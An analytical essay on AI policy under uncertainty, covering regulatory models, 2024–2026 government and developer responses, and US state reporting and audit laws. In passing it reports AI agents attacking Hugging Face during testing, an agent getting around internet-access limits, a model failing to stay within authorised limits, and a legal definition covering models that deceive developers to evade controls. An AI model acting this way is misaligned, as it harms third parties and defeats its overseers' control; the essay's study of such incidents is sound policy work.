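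A tax of 29.6 would make this developer test on 6.25 percent. But under the same tax, a second developer, who agrees with the regulator about the danger, would test on only 3.7 percent. The regulator could set a different tax for each developer if it knew what each believed. It can't ask them, because more pessimistic developers would pay less. Every developer would therefore claim to be pessimistic.

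Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users instead. In the first stage, the regulator allows a full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage, and otherwise caps the trial at the size it considers best. Both developers would use the whole 6.25 percent, because they earn money from each user and no tax discourages them. In the second stage, the regulator looks at the results and either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator doesn't need to know what any developer believes for the policy to work.

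If the first release is irreversible, a trial can't inform a later withdrawal, so the regulator allows models whose expected benefits exceed their expected damage and forbids the rest. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that limiting the number of users still works when a developer can't pay for all the damage, whereas making it pay afterwards does not. They object to taxes that charge the same rate for each user. A tax could in principle work as well as the limit, but only if it took away the revenue of any developer with more or fewer users than the right number.

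Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, in which the company restricted access to its Claude Mythos model while it learned more about the risks. They say that when they first presented their paper, many people found such behaviour implausible.

Calling the two-stage policy "optimal" assumes that the regulator's beliefs are the right basis for judging society's welfare. If the developer's 2 percent estimate is correct, the policy is worth about 3 over the two periods, while an immediate full release would be worth almost 18. About half of the loss occurs in the first period, when few people can use the model. The rest occurs in the second period, because the small trial reveals the truth only a quarter of the time, and without a result the regulator keeps the model off the market.

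Trials are also better at finding common harms than rare ones. If one user in a million would use the AI model for an attack, a trial with 10,000 ordinary users has only about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, and the chance is even lower with carefully chosen partners. Red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to misuse the AI model, would be more useful here. Guerreiro and colleagues mention it but leave it out of their own model. They also accept that making developers pay for damage works well when developers know much more than the regulator and the two mostly agree about the risk.

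### Policies that survive disagreement

An official who can't choose between several sets of assumptions can look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Researchers at RAND developed this approach, called robust decision making, for long-term planning where experts disagree about the future. They test each policy against many possible futures, find where it fails, and revise it. The table gives a very small example, with expected costs for three cases and two kinds of test.

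| Chance of danger | Loss if dangerous | Allow | Restrict | Follow a perfect test | Follow a test that errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 | 1 | 10 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 50 percent | 100 | 50 | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| 5 percent | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 2.5 | 14.3 |

Suppose the regulator accepts any policy that costs at most 5 more than the best one. Following a perfect test meets this standard in all three cases, but following the poor test meets it only in the first. In the other two, even restricting the model costs less than following the poor test. A regulator who has only the poor test could therefore restrict models that already look dangerous, or that could do unusually great damage, until a better test exists. This conclusion depends on which cases the regulator thought of, and somebody still has to decide which ones are too far-fetched to include.

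If-then commitments are another way to decide despite disagreement. A government or developer promises in advance to take a stated measure if a test finds a stated danger. A sceptic who puts the chance of danger at 1 percent and an alarmed official who puts it at 95 percent can both accept this promise, because a perfect test would lead them to the same decision. Each still thinks the test isn't worth its cost. The sceptic expects a cost of 2.1 with the promise and 1 without it, while the alarmed official expects 11.5 with the promise and 10 with a restriction and no test.

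But each would lose much more if the other side got its way. The sceptic expects to lose 10 from an unnecessary restriction, and should accept the promise if the chance of that restriction is more than about 12 percent. The alarmed official expects to lose 95 if the government allows the model, so a 2 percent chance of that is enough reason to accept. An if-then commitment is therefore most attractive when neither side is sure of winning politically.

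The "if" can refer to a risk or a capability. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable chance of harm, such as the 10 percent in the regulator example, but people who disagree about the chance will also disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. A capability threshold is based on something testers can observe, such as whether a model helps novices complete a step in making a pathogen. It is easier to check but is a less direct measure of danger, since a very capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one without any.

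Promises are also harder to keep when the test is imperfect. If a test that is wrong one time in five flags the model, the sceptic will still put the chance of danger at only about 4 percent and will want to break the promise. So a promise needs enforcement, especially if a company has made it only to itself.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose that governments focus on being able to act later. Under their "radical optionality", which LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (April 2026) announced, governments would avoid overregulating now while building the institutions and legal powers they may need if AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. Winter and Bullock reject both the precautionary principle and the opposite view, which Adam Thierer, for example, defends as "permissionless innovation", where the government only enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards.

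Their argument assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within roughly ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, that nobody knows how it will arrive or how best to govern it, that it will eventually need some governance, and that competent institutions take a long time to build. The last assumption makes waiting risky, because a government that starts hiring testers only after a dangerous model appears may get test results too late to use them.

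They want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, share what they learn with allies, and be able to test models before release. They also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions without a new statute, and voluntary standards to prevent model theft. The regulator example shows why this might pay off. If a permanent testing institute halves the price of a test from 2 to 1, testing becomes worthwhile at any chance of danger between about 1.1 and 90 percent.

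Winter and Bullock say that their measures would put only a negligible burden on companies and that taxpayers would pay for them. This seems right for hiring experts or protecting whistleblowers, but less so for mandatory testing, which can delay a product. They also argue that almost anything a government can do to improve the odds of a good transition is worth doing. That goes too far, because it would justify nearly any measure and doesn't help in choosing between them. A government with the power to regulate also won't necessarily use it well. For example, a bigger budget for the institute won't improve decisions if officials ignore the test results.

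### Asking for evidence, or asking for delay

Casper and colleagues, who argue for evidence-seeking policy, distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

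Casper and colleagues list fifteen policy goals, including registering the most capable models, having both developers and outsiders assess risks, monitoring models after release and reporting incidents. Courts could also compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. Without such duties, companies have reason not to put possible safety problems in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect can help the other side in a lawsuit. Requiring records would address this, though a company could still satisfy the rule with a vague report.

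Casper and colleagues also argue that some calls for evidence are meant to delay regulation. They describe a "deny and delay playbook" in which industries funded biased research on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, then insisted that the science wasn't ready. They print unlabelled quotations from a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also object that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect.

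The complaint about undisclosed ties is fair, but the quotations are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the historical examples come from cases where the danger turned out to be real. People who rightly asked for evidence about a harmless product probably sounded much the same. The two sides are also closer on some points than the accusation suggests. The 2024 article called for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and it supported model registration and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues say it left the role of regulators unclear.

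A better way to tell whether a demand for evidence is a delaying tactic is to ask whether the person making it would support a rule that produces the evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand how much risk AI adds compared with other computer systems. Someone who holds that view in good faith has a reason to support incident reporting, which would help measure the added risk. They could still oppose a particular reporting rule because it costs too much or collects the wrong data.

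Casper and colleagues think process rules impose very little burden. If a threshold based on computing power covers the wrong company, for example, the company does some unnecessary paperwork. They concede that the information collected under these rules might later lead to stricter laws, but argue that this would happen only because the evidence persuaded policymakers. That argument assumes policymakers respond sensibly to evidence, which its critics doubt.

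One such critic is Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur. The columnist Rikki Schlott moderated a debate between him and the physicist Max Tegmark, who is much more worried about AI, and described it in a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Etzioni said he was terrified of what the democratic process does when it regulates something people don't understand, particularly "out of fear", and he worried that politicians would exploit that fear to get elected. Both men still agreed that AI should be regulated.

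Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, makes a different criticism, which applies to calm officials as much as to frightened ones. Borrowing from the economist Harold Demsetz, Zhang argues that proposals for AI rules often compare the real world with an ideal one, and finds three fallacies in them:

- "The grass is always greener" is the assumption that government will do better because companies do badly. Regulators may lack technical expertise and react slowly.
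- "Free lunch" means ignoring what a rule costs. Zhang's example is a Chinese measure with such a strict standard for chatbots' answers that they may keep apologising instead of being useful.
- "People could be different" means holding AI to a standard that humans don't meet, such as never speaking carelessly or fully explaining every decision.

These questions are useful for any test. In the regulator example, a perfect test is never worth more than 9, so a testing scheme that costs 12, including delay and administration, is a mistake at any probability. But Zhang also expects companies under enough market pressure to keep making their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". This idealises the market in much the same way. Customers may stop using a chatbot that gives them bad answers, but they have less reason to stop using one that helps somebody attack a stranger.

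### Who should bear the cost of a mistake

Much of this dispute comes from different factual assumptions about how people learn and how well institutions work. Researchers can study how many dangerous models a test misses, what a reporting rule costs, whether strict rules drive developers abroad, and which harms appear only after release. Better answers would bring Gans closer to Acemoglu and Lensman, and Zhang closer to Casper and colleagues.

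Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the facts. A regulator that wrongly restricts a safe model deprives its developer and users of something they were entitled to, while one that wrongly allows a dangerous model may expose people who never used it to harm. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to justify any restriction to the people it affects, give extra weight to wrongful restriction, whereas someone who thinks nobody should have to bear a risk for another person's profit gives extra weight to wrongful permission. Guerreiro and colleagues choose the regulator's beliefs as the ones that count, a choice that also depends partly on who should have authority over whom.

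Suppose allowing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 and restricting any model causes a loss of 10. One official doubles the first figure to 200, and another triples the second to 30. Without a test, the first official restricts a model when the chance of danger is above 5 percent, and the second only when it is above 30 percent. If a perfect test adds a loss of 2, both would rather test at any chance between about 3 and 80 percent. A reliable test that adds little loss would therefore let them agree on most models without settling whose losses matter more, but they would have to settle that if the test were poor or came too late.

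## What moved governments and developers to act, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to assess whether those models could cause mass casualties, write safety plans and keep a way to shut the models down. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before protecting people, but he wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, when a small model in a risky setting could be just as dangerous.

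Newsom later supported a rule that produces evidence, which suggests he hadn't asked for it only to delay. He sought advice from a group of experts, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. That September he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Nothing as serious as the AI incidents of 2026 happened between the veto and the signing. Evidence probably wasn't his only concern. He pointed out in the veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Some of the biggest had opposed SB 1047, and SB 53 required much less of them.

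### A test result reaches the White House

The Trump administration mostly left AI developers alone until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could exploit software flaws at an unprecedented pace. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that a draft order from May would have given the government 90 days to review such models before release. It also reports that Trump planned to sign an order on 20 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand.

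Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and worried that it would hurt the US in its competition with China, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had reportedly objected to him in person, and many AI companies wanted a shorter review. The order Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a basis for compulsory licensing. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the cut from 90 days to 30 as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

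The evidence here was Anthropic's report of what its own model, Mythos, could do, rather than an accident or a forecast. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models* notes that federal security officials increasingly cited Mythos as evidence that cyber threats were changing fast. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make the model sound powerful, but it had also given dozens of organisations access, so the claim didn't rest on the company's word alone.

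The government wanted to use Mythos as well as guard against it. The administration had been trying to give more federal agencies access to the model so they could look for flaws in their own networks. An official with no opinion about AI catastrophe could support early access for that reason.

The test result explains fairly well why there was an order at all, but much less well why the period was 30 days, because Mythos didn't become less dangerous between the May draft and June. In between, the companies' views and Trump's worry about China had influenced the order.

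### No concern, then an accord

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Two days later, reporters asked Trump whether he was concerned about extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. He was worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind.

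Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports that on 13 September Trump complained about "very negative forces" bringing up things that he said won't happen, but added that "we could put guardrails". Sixteen days later, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves.

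Trump could have signed it without changing his mind about extinction. On the cost-benefit test used earlier for AI disasters, a measure with almost no downside is worth adopting at almost any probability of disaster. His answer on 10 September was also only about extinction, and the June order suggests he took cyberattacks at least somewhat seriously. The companies had also become less likely to object. Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a plan for doing so. Even if Trump thought the danger was imaginary, he could have wanted to reassure the public, especially if the industry didn't mind.

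Members of Congress proposed to go further. In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan announced plans for a FRONTIER Act to regulate how companies deploy advanced models. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to suspend work on very advanced AI until the government has safety rules. Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI* quotes Trahan, who cited resigning safety researchers and models escaping from their labs as reasons to act. Neither proposal had become law by the end of November, when Amodei was still outlining what a federal law might contain. The contrast with the voluntary accord is little evidence of which risks legislators believe in, because a bill needs majorities in both houses and usually the president's signature, while an accord needs only its participants to agree.

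The EU called for global rules in the week of Coxon's resignation (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The call left open what the European Commission would do itself. In July the EU had postponed its own rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and lending rather than a model escaping its developer's control, so the EU could consistently want both the delay and global rules. But calling for global rules requires very little of a government until other governments accept them.

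### An attack on a British ministry

On 3 November, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a serious cyber breach "extremely likely" and said public bodies and companies weren't ready (Stan, 2026, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*). The same day, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. In late November, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions led officials to take some of its online services down, though pensions and benefits still went out.

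Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the cyberattack on the British government indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer he said "we are confirming" it, which presented a likely explanation as certain, though this may have been a slip of the tongue. The investigation was still going on, and his office said only that the evidence suggested AI had been used (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

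The attack was poor evidence for Burnham's larger claim that day, that people could lose control of AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, attackers in the recent wave of AI-assisted attacks were using known weaknesses and had gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lack. AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is a good reason to fix old software, but it is almost no evidence about whether an AI system would resist its developer.

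The claim about control came from a letter the government's AI Security Institute had sent Burnham the day before. The institute wrote that it believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. It added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Nobody will be able to score the quoted sentence for accuracy, because it gives no probability or date and says only that something "could" happen, which is consistent with any outcome.

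The government's measures mostly respond to either the attack or the letter. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists an investigation into the attack, a review of its lessons, and a review of every department's cyber defences. The only measures it announces that are mainly about controlling AI are a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

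Some of the response was under way before the attack. A bill to toughen cyber security rules for essential services already existed, and the Budget had put another £500 million towards AI testing, cyber defences and protecting public services. After the attack, the government promised to amend the bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the rules should cover its own services. The attack therefore led at first mostly to reviews, which may be a sensible first step when nobody knows exactly what happened.

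It is hard to say how much the attack influenced the letter or Burnham's decision to publish it. Between the attack and his appearance before MPs, Burnham also spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that unconfirmed rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption also circulated that weekend.

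An earlier incident, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had led to less visible action in Britain. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about it on 4 September. In House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asks whether voluntary commitments by AI companies are still enough, and how a former AI adviser to the prime minister could take a lobbying job at Anthropic while chairing a public body that funds AI research. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July.

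### A dropped promise and several pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough. Under the new policy, it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic could withdraw this if-then commitment because it had made it only to itself. Amodei continued to warn about serious risks, so he is unlikely to have stopped worrying, and competition better explains the change.

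In August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the critical level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Like the developers that couldn't rule out in 2025 that their models could help with biological weapons, OpenAI treated the danger as present until shown otherwise.

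But OpenAI released the model even while treating the danger as present. On 1 September, it said that Astra had reached the critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. The publicly released version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. A company can more easily act on a small chance of danger when the response only restricts some uses. A commitment to withhold any model whose danger the company could not rule out would have been much stronger.

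OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents more directly. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it halted other training and use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI attributed this pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, whereas the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents involving US government websites. By the end of the month, OpenAI had shelved a newer version of Astra that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

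OpenAI could make these decisions without a view on whether AI might cause human extinction. Its agents had attacked another company, and continuing the same kind of training could have led to another attack within weeks. The risk of lawsuits and lost customers would have been a good enough reason to stop.

### Amodei's reasons and Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei has given the most explicit account of why a decision-maker changed his mind. In 2023, a pause "made little sense" to him because the models were too weak for people to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he now wants to slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

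His argument about 2023 resembles the case for delaying an irreversible release, where waiting is valuable only if people learn something from it. It is a reasonable argument against pausing all research in 2023, but a weaker one against using that time to set up regulators or train inspectors, who could have started work before the models became dangerous.

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei concedes. It alarmed him because it changed his forecast. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Another executive could accept every fact about the attack and stay calm, if she expected capabilities to grow slowly or the faults to be easy to fix.

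At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with the model's safety and security by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company also paused the general release of some new models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

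Six weeks is a noticeable delay in a race where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a much longer delay is needed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants a pause in AI research and an international deal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Both think the danger is serious, but they disagree about how long it would take to deal with.

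Sceptics doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that the company kept selling new models throughout the autumn. Anthropic's shares, which were listed on 19 November, rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. The post concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is a poor guide to what investors thought of the delay.

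According to the same post, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the listing document it filed on 26 October. The author takes this as a sign that the November announcement was old news presented as leadership. But the earlier mention also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay, since false statements to investors carry legal risk. The company had therefore decided on a delay before the attack on the British ministry and before more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Anthropic may still have timed the publicity for effect.

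### Did incidents matter more than forecasts?

The table compares five of these decisions with a likely trigger for each.

| Decision | What came before | Gap | Legally binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California signs SB 53, September 2025 | Expert report, June 2025 | 3 months | Yes |
| US order on early access, 2 June 2026 | Mythos results, April | Up to 2 months | No |
| OpenAI announces a training pause, 18 August | It finds that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, 20 July | 4 weeks | No |
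| White House accord, 29 September | Coxon's warning, 8 September | 3 weeks | No |
| British cyber reviews, 30 November | Attack on the ministry | Under a week | No |

OpenAI's pause and the British reviews fit the idea that visible incidents prompt action. In both cases, the people who decided were also responsible for what had gone wrong, and the measures dealt with that problem. The evidence that incidents prompt action on larger dangers is much weaker. Coxon's warning, a forecast, set off a week of political argument in September. The July attack on Hugging Face hadn't obviously done the same, though independent reports on it came out in late August and may have contributed to the September argument. The only law in the table followed an expert report, and the US order followed a test result.

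Incidents and forecasts also combine to prompt action. Narayan's warning about a breach came true within a month, and the Budget money and the cyber security bill suggest the government was already acting on such worries. An incident may mainly bring forward measures that officials had prepared because of a forecast. If so, counting triggers will credit the incident with earlier work.

Coincidences of timing can make incidents look more important than they are. Suppose a notable AI incident becomes public every two weeks on average, at random times. A decision on a randomly chosen day then has an 86 percent chance of coming within four weeks after an incident, even if the people deciding have never heard of it. By autumn 2026, incidents were frequent enough for this to be a problem. It doesn't apply to the British reviews, because Burnham's office stated their purpose, but it does apply to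 the accord.

### Beliefs or interests

Interests seem better at explaining how strong a measure was than why anyone adopted it. For example, Mythos made the White House want early access, and industry pressure and fear of losing to China help explain why the White House got 30 days of voluntary access. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one, but wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days from every company. Both figures presumably reflect the same worry about AI building its own successors, and the difference makes sense if a long wait is too expensive for one company alone.

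Amodei's legislative proposals are harder to explain by self-interest alone. He wants regulators to be able to block releases, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company that cared only about profit would have little reason to ask for either. Self-interest could still be the explanation, because asking carries little risk while Congress isn't passing anything, and rules binding every company would hurt Anthropic less than acting alone. But self-interest could explain the opposite proposals just as easily.

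The main weakness of explaining a company's decisions by its interests is that the explanation can fit whatever the company does, unless somebody says beforehand which interest will outweigh the others. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, competition was the obvious motive. When it delayed training nine months later, people could point to its reputation with investors and staff.

Suppose a company would announce a six-week delay 80 percent of the time if it sincerely feared its next model, and 50 percent of the time if it only wanted good publicity. An observer who had considered the two motives equally likely should become only about 62 percent sure, after such an announcement, that the fear is sincere. A longer delay would be stronger evidence, especially if a rival released a better model in the meantime, because few companies would accept that just for publicity.

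People's interests can also shape what they believe. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make AI risks small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting a good example. Amodei could reply that he chose the strategy because he already held the belief. Trump's confidence that extinction won't happen also suits his aim of staying ahead of China. An outsider can't tell from either man's decisions whether the belief or the interest came first.

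This section's conclusions rest on about a dozen decisions, chosen because they were in the news. Journalists report decisions that follow an incident but rarely write about ministers who read about the same incident and did nothing. The decisions also influenced each other, so they aren't independent cases. Amodei's September essay responded to OpenAI's incident, the accord came after that essay, and Burnham spoke to Amodei two days before addressing MPs.

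For a fairer test, researchers could first list every serious AI incident, published test result and prominent forecast over several years, without looking at what followed, and then count how often a government or developer acted within a few months. They would also need to compare that rate with the rate in ordinary months, since governments and companies make decisions about AI all the time. The test would still miss private warnings, which may matter a great deal. The public knows about the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham only because he asked the institute to publish it.

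## Laws and bodies meant to produce better evidence

Burnham could choose whether to make the AI Security Institute's letter public, and AI developers have long had a similar choice about what they learn from testing their own models. Several laws now limit that choice. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. The three state laws come close to what Casper and colleagues call evidence-seeking policy. They focus on transparency and reporting (DLA Piper, 2026) and put few limits on what developers build or release.

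### Publishing a safety plan

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the plan covers which capabilities would make the developer worry about a catastrophe, what it would do about them, and how it makes such decisions. The developer must review the plan once a year and publish any change within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, and it may not lie about catastrophic risks or about whether it is following its plan. New York requires identical plans and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers also have to disclose the results of their risk assessments and how involved outside evaluators were.

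SB 53 lets a developer drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but the developer must announce the change within a month and cannot legally claim to be keeping a promise it has abandoned. Customers and legislators can therefore rely more on a developer's current plan, though the developer may still change it later.

The developer still decides what goes into the plan, including which tests to run. As the earlier launch example showed, it can earn more by picking a test that misses dangers. Publishing the plan helps a bit, since outside researchers can point out weak tests. It helps much less if the plan is too vague to tell what the developer will do, which is what critics mean when they expect paperwork without insight. Nobody has yet measured whether published plans have changed what developers test or release.

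### Reporting what went wrong

The state laws also make developers report serious incidents to officials, and sooner if somebody's life is in danger.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Normal time limit for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
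| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

New York's law defines an incident narrowly. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. A developer also has to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so the company could have argued that this exception applied. The incident that did so much to change Amodei's mind might therefore not have been reported to the New York office, even if the law had been in force. A wider definition would cover near misses, which Kolt and colleagues wanted developers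 to report, but it would also produce many trivial reports.

California covers some of this gap in another way. Every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials therefore learn something about systems that no customer has seen, but the public doesn't, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* lets developers submit these summaries confidentially. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. The state can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it must first consider trade secrets and public safety, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

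This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check anything, but it also weakens the usual reason a duty to disclose discourages testing. In the launch example, a bad result cost the developer 60 because customers saw it. If only an official sees the result and does nothing, the developer loses no sales and is left with 105 if it tests, compared with 100 if it doesn't. If the official acts and the launch is then worth only 40, testing leaves the developer with 93 on average, so it would rather not test. The developer tests as long as it thinks the chance of the official acting on a bad result is below about 42 percent. A confidential reporting law therefore produces the most testing when officials rarely act on the reports. Unless developers also have a duty to test, such a law is a good way to learn about AI in general but a poor way to stop a particular launch.

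Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of incidents with the companies' names removed. Until then, the public can't tell how many reports the law has produced.

Fines won't do much to make developers report. In Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can seek them, according to a summary of the law by the software reseller Carahsoft. If one unit in the launch example is worth $1 million, hiding a bad result earns the developer $60 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to get caught, and a real launch can be worth far more than $100 million. These laws therefore depend heavily on the developer's reputation and on its staff.

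### Employees who speak up

All the rules described so far rely on companies to tell the truth about themselves. Whistleblower protections make it safer for employees to contradict them. SB 53 strengthens protections for staff who report AI safety violations. Illinois has similar protections and confidential reporting channels, which Cooley (2026) describes as a way to raise safety concerns before they become critical incidents. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has opened its own whistleblower tool.

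A small change in employees' willingness to report a danger can change whether the developer publishes it. In the launch example, the developer published a danger only if it estimated the chance of exposure at above 30 percent. Suppose twenty employees know about the danger, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of exposure is then 18 percent, and the developer hides the danger. If legal protection raises each employee's chance of reporting to 2 percent, the chance of exposure rises to 33 percent, and the developer publishes.

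Real employees don't decide independently, since the same manager or the same share options may keep all twenty quiet. The calculation also assumes that customers find out. If an employee reports to a confidential state channel, the company may lose no sales, and then only the officials' response can deter it. Protection against dismissal also can't help employees who don't know about the danger, and they probably won't know if the company tells few people about its most sensitive tests.

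### Auditors

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. From 2028, a developer must hire a qualified outsider every year to check whether it is following its own safety plan. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the report.

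An auditor could fix selective publication by checking a small random sample of a company's tests. In the earlier example, a company ran thirty tests and hid the ten bad results. An auditor who had the full list and checked five tests at random would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one hidden result. This only works if the list is complete, so the auditor would also need to search records such as computing logs and staff messages for tests missing from it.

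A more serious limit is that the audit compares the company with its own plan. A developer can pass by promising very little and doing it, but may fail if it promises a lot and misses a deadline, so an audit rule could push developers towards modest plans. Publishing the plans works against this because anyone can see how modest they are, but someone has to care enough to compare them with other companies' plans.

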